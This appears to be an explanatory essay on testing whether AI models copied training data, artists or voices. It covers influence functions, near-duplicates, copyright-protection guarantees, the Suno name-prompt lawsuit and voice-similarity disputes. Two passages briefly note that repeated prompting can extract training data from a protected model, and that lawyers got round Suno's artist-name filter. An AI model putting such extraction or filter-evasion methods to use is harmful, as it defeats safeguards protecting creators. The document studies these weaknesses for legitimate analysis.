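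One experiment shows that a model can produce the same kind of fact from memory or by working it out. Researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on invented job applications, each with a portal number computed from other details in the application by an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models linked each number to the applicant's name and ID instead. Memorisation also increased with more passes through the data, smaller datasets and higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step). A score from one training run is therefore a poor guide to a model trained in another way.

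### Estimates without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of a document from the trained model itself. The influence of a training document z on the model's prediction of a text x is approximately

influence(z, x) ≈ gₓᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that text responds to a small change in each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when the weights move. If a model has two weights, gₓ is (2, 0), g_z is (3, 1), and H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the influence is 2 × 3 / 2 + 0 × 1 / 1 = 3. A document with the gradient (0, 5) would have no influence on x, because it affects only the second weight, which makes no difference to x.

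Real models have billions of weights, so H is far too large to compute, and researchers use compressed approximations. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The method is therefore feasible for large models, but its results may still be inaccurate.

To test these estimates, researchers remove random sets of documents, retrain, and see how well the estimates rank the results. A rank correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed 1% of the data at a time. Their estimates reached a correlation of 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters, they reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

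MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in a document's weighting would have affected the final model. It keeps the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so it estimates what this particular model would have done without the document, not what a newly trained model would do on average. As noted earlier, an outsider can't establish what one particular letter would have contained under another name, but a developer who has recorded the random choices made in training can answer the equivalent question about a model.

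Predicting the effect of leaving out a document is much harder over long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. When the researchers capped these numbers, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the results of retraining was only 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another, which could easily be chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identifies the length of training as a main source of error in related methods.

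Even accurate estimates may apply only to a single training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different random seeds, batch sizes and training algorithms, and the rankings were almost unrelated (correlations from −0.01 to 0.09). Patterns for whole categories of text were much more stable. When the researchers removed all worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random text. If large models behave similarly, a document could matter to one model and hardly affect another trained on the same data.

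*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and found that different types of method only partly agreed about which documents were influential. Retraining doesn't settle every disagreement, because its results also vary from run to run (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). An influence score is therefore weak evidence about a single document unless someone has checked the method against retraining on a similar model.

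### When the training data contain a near-duplicate

Suppose the university's archive also holds a preprint of Marta's paper that differs from the published version by a few words. A model needs only one of the two to learn the text:

| Versions in the training data | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Both | 80% |
| Published paper only | 80% |
| Preprint only | 80% |
| Neither | 40% |

If the university starts with the whole archive and removes the published paper, nothing changes. Nothing changes if it removes only the preprint either. Tested one at a time, each document appears to have no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 40 percentage points. (A later section deals with such cases in general.)

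Random selections reveal part of the effect. If each document has a 50% chance of being in a model's training data, half the models without the published paper will still have the preprint. Those models average 60% on the text, so the paper's measured memorisation is 0.20 instead of 0.40. In general, with k interchangeable versions and a probability r of including each one,

measured memorisation = full effect × (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹

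With five versions and r = 0.5, the result is only 0.025, although the model knows the text just as well as before.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found a similar pattern in real models. They took 1,000 unique question-and-answer pairs and another 100 pairs in five versions each, one with the original answer and four with a single token of the answer replaced at random. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time including each item with a probability of 50%. Self-influence, the reduction in a text's loss from training on that text, averaged 1.410 for the unique items and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates.

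Yet the models reproduced the items with near-duplicates more accurately. Given only the question, they wrote answers with an average similarity to the original of 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.070 for unique items. Some of these answers were close to verbatim, but results varied widely. Judging the risk of reproduction by self-influence alone would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Self-influence fell by about two-thirds, much less than the formula predicts for five interchangeable versions, probably because each extra version helped the model learn the answer slightly better.

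Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at the influence of every training text on the one in question. For unique items, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For items with near-duplicates, it was only 1.3 times as large. If the ratio is close to 1, removing a single document may be the wrong test. The method also works on unaltered data. In a standard image collection, one picture had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and an almost identical picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

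The tester has to decide whether to leave out only the document or also other material like it. Triantafillou and colleagues draw a similar line for methods that delete data from trained models. "Untraining" removes the effect of particular examples, while "unlearning" removes the effect of everything that represents the same concept or behaviour. A model can pass a test for untraining and still produce the text.

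### Completing text after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when a developer removes memorised text and trains again. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers deleted all these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

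When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact matches, the new model could still complete about 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, it could still complete about 1%. They searched the original data for a random sample of the passages the model could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one. With stricter deletion, the passages it could complete were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model independently composed a distinctive passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, notes that many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which are likely to exist in many slightly different copies.

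Liu and colleagues also did the reverse: they made models complete text that was absent from their training data. They chose recent texts, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. Some versions contained short, overlapping pieces of the text surrounded by random tokens. Others had tokens replaced at intervals, or capital and small letters switched at random, which changes how the text splits into tokens. No version shared a run of tokens with the original long enough for a standard search to detect. After fine-tuning on these versions, models could complete the original word for word.

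A model that reproduces an author's article may have learned it from another website, as with the novels discussed earlier, so the author can't conclude that the developer used the copy on her own site. Liu and colleagues' results also undermine developers' common argument that the model can't have copied the article because a search of the training data found no match. A search for exact matches can miss altered copies and scattered pieces.

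If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, the author can still conclude that the passage or something close to it was very probably in the training data. Nobody could have made even the scrambled versions without the original article. Reproduction is therefore good evidence that the output depends on the author's work, though it does little to show which document brought that work into the training data.

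### A model that never had access to the work

In the United States, a copyright owner who alleges copying generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's rights. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to C. The real model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every work C,

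p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs that are substantially similar to C. Suppose the safe model has a 10⁻³⁰ probability of writing something substantially similar to a certain poem. If k is 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely to do so, which is a probability of about 10⁻²⁷. If the user pastes the poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, both models will reproduce it. The condition permits this because the poem came from the user.

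Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model without retraining for every work. The developer splits the training data in two, making sure that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each (q₁ and q₂). A combined model then takes the lower of the two probabilities for every output:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Z is the sum of these lower values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. One of the two models never saw the poem, so it serves as the safe model. The combined model can be at most 1/Z times as likely as the safe model to produce the poem. If the two distributions overlap by a quarter, Z is 0.25, so the combined model is at most four times as likely to produce it, and k is 2.

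The guarantee weakens when the two models disagree. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a combined model can return a copyrighted work word for word in response to a prompt that describes only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. In the paper's example, the prompt describes the Dr. Seuss book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Suppose the first model always answers with the book, while the second gives the book a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. The book is the only text that both models could produce, so after the division by Z, the combined model always returns it. The formula still holds, but k is about 664, which allows almost any output.

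Cohen's second proof shows that a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct all of the training data, because each answer can reveal up to k bits of it, even when k is small for every prompt. Both proofs rely on training procedures designed to expose the weakness, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice. In an experiment, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi also used repeated prompting to extract copyrighted material from a protected model, although the version they attacked differed somewhat from the original design.

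Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object on legal grounds. According to Cohen, they argue that someone who copied a work from its owner can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The objection is strongest when the "safe" model has learned the work from a near-duplicate, because the developer would then be using one copy to excuse another. Vyas and colleagues' definition rules this out in principle by requiring that the safe model had no access to the work. In practice, the developer would have to find every copy, excerpt and adaptation, which several critics consider infeasible for the huge data sets used to train large models.

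Cohen's repair takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers recreate a product from a description without seeing the original. The comparison model is trained without the work or anything derived from it. Cohen also considers everything a user does with the model, including sending many prompts, rather than each answer separately. A user is blameless if their probability of copying with the comparison model is at most β. The training procedure passes if every blameless user's probability of copying with the real model is at most κ.

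Differential privacy, an established technique that adds random noise during training, can meet this standard. It guarantees that adding or removing any one item changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most about e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. In contrast, near access-freeness limits only what a model outputs, so its weights could contain the entire training set. Cohen proved that differential privacy gives a bound of approximately

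κ ≈ e^ε × β × N

where N is the number of copyrighted works to which the training data give access. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and β = 10⁻⁹, the risk of copying is at most about 3%. With β = 10⁻⁶, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β somewhere between these two values, and describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

The proof also requires that at most one item in the training data derives from each copyrighted work. If three items derive from the same work, removing all three can change the probabilities by a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million, instead of e⁵, or about 148. The developer would therefore have to decide before training which items, including parodies, adaptations and partial copies, derive from which works.

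## What does typing an artist's name into a generator prove?

Few people can retrain a commercial model without an artist's work, but anyone with an account can type in the artist's name and see what comes out. The lawsuit against the AI music company Suno relies heavily on this kind of evidence. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle, filed it on 31 August 2026, mainly under right-of-publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their name and likeness (recognisable features such as their face, voice or manner of performing).

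The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) calls the name "the proof of causation" because "nothing but the name went in". This shows that the user didn't ask for a fiddle or a gravelly voice, so Suno's system must have added them. It doesn't show which part of the system added them, what that part had learned from, or whether a different name would have produced the same result.

### The demonstrations

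The lawyers entered the names of about 20 musicians and bands into Suno. According to Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026), they say "Jason Isbell" produced an Americana song with clear male vocals and a country twang. "Ed Calle", the name of a Florida saxophonist, produced two Latin jazz songs with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees. "Jon Langford", the name of a musician who mixes punk with country, produced punk-country songs in two versions of Suno's model. Suno has a filter meant to block artists' names, but the lawyers found ways around it for several famous ones.

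Most of these demonstrations lack a comparison. The closest to a substitution test involves two Chicago rappers, Common and Chief Keef. Common's legal name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, produced reflective hip-hop with background soul vocals and a picture of sunlight on a cracked street. Chief Keef's name produced harsher, bleaker rap and a picture of an alley at night. These contrasts match the two men's music.

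But the lawyers changed several things besides the artist. They used version 5.5 of the model for Common and version 5 for Chief Keef. They typed Common's name normally and Chief Keef's in an altered form, and they used a legal name for one and a stage name for the other. The complaint also describes only one song per rapper in detail, and the people who judged the resemblance knew which name was in the prompt for each song.

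One lyric in the song for Common reads "Three names, one man". The lawyers take this as a sign that the system associated the three words with one person. But a program that writes lyrics might produce the same line for any three-part name. The lawyers could have checked this by entering an invented one.

### Suno's answer

Suno says its software translates artists' names into general style tags. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) gives the company's example of "Duran Duran" becoming "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The lawyers found that Suno replaced Taylor Swift's name with "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop". They argue that the system must have recognised Swift to choose these tags. That is true, but a list of artists and their genres would be enough for this, so the model that generates the audio would not need any information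 about Swift.

The two sides also disagree about whether Suno used artists' names in training. The *Class Action Complaint* alleges "on information and belief" that Suno systematically paired recordings with the names of the musicians who made them. That legal phrase means the lawyers believe the claim but can't yet prove it directly. Suno says it intentionally does not use artists' names as a category of training metadata (the labels attached to recordings).

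Suno rejected the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe but still produced a salsa song, with vocals that the lawyers describe as imitating his bright, slightly nasal voice. If Suno replaced the name with "salsa", other salsa songs might have the same kind of vocals. The complaint doesn't report what Suno produced from "salsa" alone, which is the evidence needed to check this.

### Four routes from a name to a song

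A name could affect a song in at least four ways, and several could operate at once.

| Route | How it would work | A demonstration that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | The model learned from an artist's recordings labelled with the artist's name | Vocals said to match Buddy Guy's timbre and phrasing |
| Text | Part of the system learned about the artist from articles, reviews or lyrics | A moonwalk and a white glove for Michael Jackson |
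| Tags | A separate step replaces the name with genres | "Pop" and "Country" for Taylor Swift |
| Cues in the name | The words or the language suggest a style | Orchestral jazz for "Maria Schneider Orchestra" |

Some of the most striking demonstrations are weak evidence that Suno learned from recordings. For Michael Jackson, Suno produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a white glove in the lyrics and on the cover. The glove is a visual detail, so the system probably learned about it from text or pictures. For Lowery's band Camper Van Beethoven, the lawyers point out that Suno's description, "quirky late-1980s alternative rock", resembles a 1988 review in the *New York Times*. A system trained on reviews of the band could easily write such a description without having learned from its music.

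Cues in the name could explain part of other results. The name of the Hawaiian singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole produced gentle music with a ukulele, but an invented Hawaiian name might have done the same. "The Chicks" produced layered female harmonies, which could come from the slang meaning of "chicks", and the lyrics repeatedly use the word as a form of address. The song's prominent fiddle is harder to explain by the slang meaning.

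Swapping Common for Chief Keef cannot distinguish these routes, because all four could lead to different songs. Replacing a real name with an invented one that has similar cues shows whether the system has learned anything about the real artist. Comparing two artists whose names Suno replaces with the same tags tests whether the tags are the only route. If they are, both names should produce the same distribution of songs, and any difference beyond sampling noise would show that something else about the name affects the output.

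Separating the effect of recordings from the effect of text is the hardest part, because artists with many recordings usually have a lot written about them too. Buddy Bolden, a cornet player who helped create New Orleans jazz and left no known recordings, is a useful test case. If his name reliably produced early jazz with a cornet, the system could not have learned that association from his playing. It might still have learned it from other musicians' recordings, since several have recorded tunes with his name in the title. Session musicians provide the opposite test, because they may play on thousands of recordings while few people write about how they sound.

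### A new model trained on different music

On 9 September 2026, nine days after the musicians sued, Suno released a new model, v6, and retired the older ones. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on different data. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) reports that the data included music licensed from companies such as Warner, and information about which of two generated songs users preferred. Some reports describe the data as licensed music only, which leaves out the preference information. Suno says the data did not include any from Universal or Sony. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) adds that the company also used what it had learned from its earlier models, both technically and about preferences.

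The musicians' lawyers then entered all the names from the original complaint into v6. *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발* (송, 2026) reports their claim that the model accepted every name and produced matching music. If Suno's account of the training data is right, music that matches an artist's name is weaker evidence that the model trained on that artist's recordings. On that account, v6 should not have learned from The Chicks' best-known albums, which came out on Sony labels, but the lawyers say it still responded to the members' names.

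Two of those members, Emily Strayer and Martie Maguire, play the banjo and the fiddle respectively. Typing "Emily Strayer" produced a song with a rolling banjo, and typing "Martie Maguire" produced a Texas country song and another that Suno called "Fiddle Dance". Because they belong to the same band, a program that replaced each name with the band's genre would treat them alike. If the difference held up over many runs, it would be good evidence that the names conveyed more than a genre. But country songs often feature both instruments, and the lawyers may have chosen the clearest examples.

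The result for the salsa bandleader Willie Colón is less informative than it looks. The lawyers typed "Willie Colon" without the accent, and v6 produced salsa led by a trombone, his instrument, and restored the accent in the lyrics. But Colón is a common Spanish surname, so a program could add the accent without any information about him, and trombones are common in salsa.

Even a model trained only on licensed music might have learned something from an unlicensed artist's sound. The licensed music may include cover versions or close imitations, similar to the near-duplicates in the previous section. The preference data could also carry over some of the artist's influence if users of an older model consistently chose the song that sounded more like the artist they had named.

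Suno's own statements are better evidence than name prompts of what the older models learned from. The *Class Action Complaint* quotes Suno as saying that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno admitted, in a separate case brought by record labels, to obtaining audio from YouTube for training. These admissions make it likely that the plaintiffs' recordings were in the training data, but they don't show whether Suno labeled those recordings with the musicians' names.

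### A better test

Now that Suno has retired the older models, outsiders can't repeat the original demonstrations with proper controls, but they could still test v6. To find out what the name "Jason Isbell" adds to a song, a researcher would decide in advance how many songs to generate, keep every one, and use the same model version, settings and way of typing names throughout. The researcher would need four kinds of prompt: Isbell's name, an invented name that sounds similar, the name of an obscure Americana singer, and the genre tags that Suno substitutes for Isbell's name.

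Suno lets users supply lyrics, so the researcher gives every song the same ones. This prevents the system from putting an artist's name or biography into the words. Listeners who know Isbell's music then hear pairs of songs without titles, descriptions or cover images. One song in each pair was generated from Isbell's name and the other from a different prompt. The listener picks the one that sounds more like him. If the two prompts were equivalent, listeners would pick the song from Isbell's name half the time.

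The table shows two invented sets of results, each based on 100 different pairs per row:

| Compared with songs from | Isbell's name chosen, result A | Isbell's name chosen, result B |
|---|---|---|
| An invented name | 90 | 90 |
| An obscure Americana singer's name | 55 | 80 |
| Genre tags alone | 52 | 78 |

With 100 pairs, a score of 61 or more is significant at the 5% level. In result A, the system responds to Isbell's name, but there is no clear sign that the name adds anything to the genre tags. In result B, listeners find the output for Isbell's name closer to his music than the output for the genre tags or the other singer's name. A demonstration that used only Isbell's name could look equally convincing in both cases.

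Result A would not rule out a small effect. If listeners could pick the right song 60% of the time, the researcher would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing several names of each kind would also be better than testing one, as in the hiring audits.

If the researcher gets result B, the next step is to enter the description that Suno displays with each song as a new prompt, without the artist's name. For Buddy Guy, the description included a slow shuffle of about 74 beats per minute, an overdriven guitar and raw, conversational vocals. If listeners can't tell the new songs from those made with the name, the description may contain all the information that matters.

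A description without a name can still point to one source. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the words "videogame, plumber" were enough to make image generators draw Nintendo's Mario. Replacing an artist's name with tags therefore makes the output more general only if the tags fit many artists.

The controls matter most for little-known musicians. Isbell's lawyers want to represent every musician whose name produces something specific to that performer, a group they call "self-defining". A listener may immediately recognise a resemblance to a famous singer, but if an obscure blues guitarist's name produces a blues song, the song might reflect knowledge of that guitarist, a genre tag or just a name that sounds like a blues musician's. Without invented names for comparison, nobody can tell who belongs to the group.

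Suno's engineers could settle much of this by recording what text reaches the audio model after a user enters a name, and by checking whether the training labels contained names. Outsiders can only infer these things from the songs.

### What the courts have decided

On 3 November 2026, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. Klein reports that the company compared using an artist's name in a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" and argued that the First Amendment protects such descriptions. It also argued that federal copyright law doesn't protect artistic style, so states can't protect it through publicity rights.

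The musicians filed an amended complaint on 24 November, adding 16 plaintiffs and the tests of v6. The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new filing, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). An amended complaint normally replaces the original, so a motion to dismiss the original becomes moot. The reports mention no ruling on the merits, and 송 notes that the order's text was not yet public on 26 November. The denial therefore doesn't show that the judge accepted name prompts as proof, and Suno can normally file a new motion against the amended complaint.

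Even a ruling against Suno at this stage would not validate the demonstrations, because a judge deciding such a motion generally assumes the alleged facts are true. In a separate copyright case, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*, the plaintiffs identified no output that copied their own songs. They offered about 100 examples involving other people's songs, which the judge found sufficient for now.

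The musicians may also be able to win without proving that Suno trained on their recordings. Their lawyers rely on a 1992 decision in which a federal appeals court allowed the television presenter Vanna White to sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and dress beside a game board like the one on her show. The advertisement didn't use White's name, and Samsung's designers didn't need to copy a recording of her to evoke her. If the same reasoning applies to Suno, a song based on articles about Isbell could infringe his rights. A substitution test can't settle that legal question.

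The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz raised similar claims earlier, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. They sued several makers of image generators in January 2023, partly because users could ask for pictures in the style of a named artist. Judge William Orrick dismissed their right-of-publicity claims that October because they had not explained how the companies used their names to advertise or sell products, but he allowed them to try again.

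The artists then made different claims about names, under federal trademark law. They alleged that the chief executive of Midjourney, one of the companies, had published a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles its generator could imitate, and that this falsely suggested the artists' endorsement. In August 2024, Orrick let that claim proceed. The list could mislead a customer regardless of how the generator learned the styles, so this claim also leaves the question about training open.

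### How many pictures does a name need?

Image generators are easier to study than Suno because researchers can search the training data of some of them. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each of many public figures and artists, they counted the training images of that person or of that artist's work, generated new images using the name, and measured how closely the results resembled the originals. Resemblance rose sharply at roughly 200 to 600 training images, depending on the model and on whether it was imitating faces or artistic styles. They call this number the imitation threshold.

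Comparing people this way avoids having to retrain a model with different numbers of images, but it assumes that the people don't differ in any other way that matters. A painter with 1,000 images in the training data may also have a more distinctive style, or more captions that name the painter correctly. The threshold is also specific to these models, which are now old, and can't be applied to a music generator.

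The share of artists a model can imitate may be fairly small. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri et al., 2024) examined 372 prolific artists and three image generators, and found that simple prompts containing an artist's name put only about 20% of the artists at risk of having their style copied. A failed imitation would not show that an artist's pictures were missing from the training data, since the model might have trained on too few of them or failed to connect them with the name.

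After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, users complained that the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski no longer produced pictures in his style. Many assumed that the company had removed his work, but its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told *The Verge* that it had not filtered out artists. The new version used a different text encoder, the component that turns the words of a prompt into numbers for the image model. The old encoder had apparently learned much more about artists' names.

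A model can also learn to respond to a new name without any change to its weights. In *An Image Is Worth One Word*, Gal and colleagues (2022) gave an image generator three to five pictures of an object or a style and searched for an input that would make it produce similar ones. They attached that input to an invented word, which users could put in a prompt like any other. The generator could already produce something close to the style and lacked only a word for it.

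## Can comparison with other people show whose voice was copied?

Companies usually give an AI voice an invented name, so in these disputes, unlike with Suno, the tester often has no artist's name to replace in a prompt. When listeners think they recognise a finished voice, the tester can instead change the person it is compared with. If the voice is much closer to one actress's than to hundreds of others, the company may have copied her. The strength of this evidence depends on who the others are and what else could explain the resemblance.

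### How software scores a resemblance

Engineers build voice-comparison software by training a neural network on recordings of thousands of people to identify which of them is speaking. The software cuts each recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy at different frequencies. The network condenses these measurements into one list of numbers, often about 200 of them, called an embedding. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists, even if the words differ and the person was not in the training recordings.

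A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. With only two numbers in each list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Scores range from −1 to 1.

To interpret this score, which isn't a probability, a tester needs to know what the same software gives for pairs of recordings known to come from one person and for pairs from different people. Mood, microphones and background noise affect the score, so two recordings of one person rarely score close to 1, and two strangers with the same accent can score well above 0. Networks also differ, so 0.6 might be a strong sign of a match in one system and unremarkable in another.

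### Sky and the other actresses

Researchers at Arizona State University found Scarlett Johansson's voice closer to OpenAI's "Sky" voice than those of 98% of about 600 actresses. The remaining 2% is about 12 people. NPR, which had asked for the analysis, reported that the software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer to Sky than Johansson was. This degree of resemblance therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice, since other actresses' voices resemble Sky at least as closely.

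Even first place would not have settled the matter, since someone has to come first in any list of 600.

The researchers also found that Sky's voice was slightly higher and less breathy than Johansson's, and far more expressive than her normal speaking voice. The estimated length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) was identical, but many women have vocal tracts of about the same length. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

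In IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice*, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, a company that detects deepfakes, reported no evidence of a match between Sky and Johansson and thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned her voice. This is compatible with the university's result, because Gupta checked whether the two voices matched, while the university ranked actresses by resemblance. Both results would be expected if Sky's voice came from a different woman who sounds rather like Johansson.

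That is close to OpenAI's account. The company says it hired another actress months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, first approached Johansson about licensing her voice. It has not named her, citing her privacy and safety. According to IT Brew, OpenAI chose Sky and four other voices from more than 400 submissions, and the *Washington Post* found support for the company's account in documents, recordings and interviews.

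With that many submissions, a resemblance could easily arise by chance. If, for example, 2% of actresses sound as much like Johansson as Sky does, and 200 of the submissions came from women, about four of those women would sound that much like her. A company that wanted such a voice could still have picked one of the four on purpose. Altman asked Johansson twice for permission to use her voice, and on the day of the demonstration he posted the word "her", the title of a film in which she voices an AI. Those facts are evidence about what OpenAI intended, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

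### David Greene and Google's podcast host

David Greene presented *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In 2024, Google added a feature to its NotebookLM software that turns a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. A former colleague emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Greene had not, and he sued Google in January 2026.

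Greene's complaint in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) relies partly on a test by an unnamed forensic company. The company reports a confidence of 53% to 60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google used Greene's voice to train the software, and it regards anything above 50% as relatively high. These percentages appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100, since an exhibit lists scores between 0.53 and 0.61 from four speaker-recognition models. They can't be probabilities, because the scale includes negative values. The percentages therefore measure how similar the voices are, and the company inferred from that similarity that Google used Greene's voice for training.

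The company also compared the male AI host with four other male NPR presenters. The highest score was about 0.35, for a recording of A Martínez. The same recording scored about 0.34 against Greene, so two different people can reach that level. Greene's scores against the host are clearly higher, which is some evidence that the host resembles him in particular and not NPR presenters in general.

But four men are a very small comparison group. If the order were random, each of the five would have a 20% chance of coming first. With 19 other presenters, the chance would fall to 5%. Even 5% would understate Greene's chance of coming first if his voice had not been copied, because the company tested him after listeners had already picked him out for resembling the host.

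Google told The Washington Post, in *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it* (2026), that the sound of the male voice "is based on a paid professional actor Google hired". If so, the actor is the most important person missing from the comparison. If the actor's recordings scored 0.85 against the AI host using the same software, Greene's 0.60 would be easy to explain as a resemblance between Greene and the actor. If the actor scored only 0.40, Google would have much more to explain.

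Recordings of the actor still wouldn't show everything that went into the voice. Developers often train a voice model on many speakers before adapting it to one. Greene alleges that Google used voice data matching his in AudioLM, a model that generates realistic speech. Google says the sound is based on an actor, which could be true even if Greene's broadcasts were in the earlier training data. In that case, the broadcasts might have had little or no effect on this voice.

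Interpreting the score also requires a set of known matches. A tester could take AI voices built from identified people and compare each with recordings of that person. In the Sky dispute, the software engineer Peter Marreck did something similar on a small scale when he cloned Johansson's voice with a commercial service and compared the clone with Sky. Greene's result fits his claim if clones typically score 0.60 against the original speaker, but fits it badly if they nearly always score above 0.80.

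Greene's lawyers also uploaded excerpts from two episodes of his current-affairs podcast to NotebookLM, and supplied audio of the AI hosts' discussions alongside those excerpts. The shared subject matter makes it harder to compare the voices alone, because the AI host may repeat Greene's phrases. If the AI host, Greene and several other presenters all read the same text unconnected with Greene, listeners would have only the voices to compare.

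### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have a standard way to combine known matches and known non-matches. They calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than another:

LR = P(score | the voice came from this person) / P(score | the voice came from someone else)

A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 supports the second. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. The forensic expert reports only the ratio, because the odds before the test depend on other evidence, such as contracts and emails, which the judge or jury weighs.

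The ratio for a score between 0.55 and 0.60 depends on who "someone else" might be. The figures below are invented. They assume that 12% of AI voices score in that range against the person they came from, and the last column also assumes that the odds before the test were 1 to 10.

| Who else the voice might have come from | Share scoring in this range | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it came from this person |
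|---|---|---|---|
| Any man | 0.1% | 120 | 92% |
| A male American radio presenter | 1% | 12 | 55% |
| An actor chosen for a public-radio manner | 6% | 2 | 17% |

The score is the same in every row. If an expert used men in general as the comparison group, the result would be correct but irrelevant, since nobody suggests that Google picked a man at random to present a podcast. The third row is closest to Google's account. A reviewer quoted in Greene's complaint described the hosts as having "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", so many candidates for the job might have sounded somewhat like an NPR presenter.

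The ratio can also count against the person who complains. If only 0.5% of true clones scored between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 1% of presenters, the ratio would be 0.5. The forensic company's score would then make it less likely that Google had cloned Greene, even though the company called the score "relatively high".

Suppose that Google hired an actor who sounds almost exactly like Greene. A voice built from the actor's recordings would score about the same against Greene's voice as one built from Greene's own recordings. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the test could not distinguish between the two explanations. Longer recordings and better software would help only if they revealed a remaining difference between the two men's voices.

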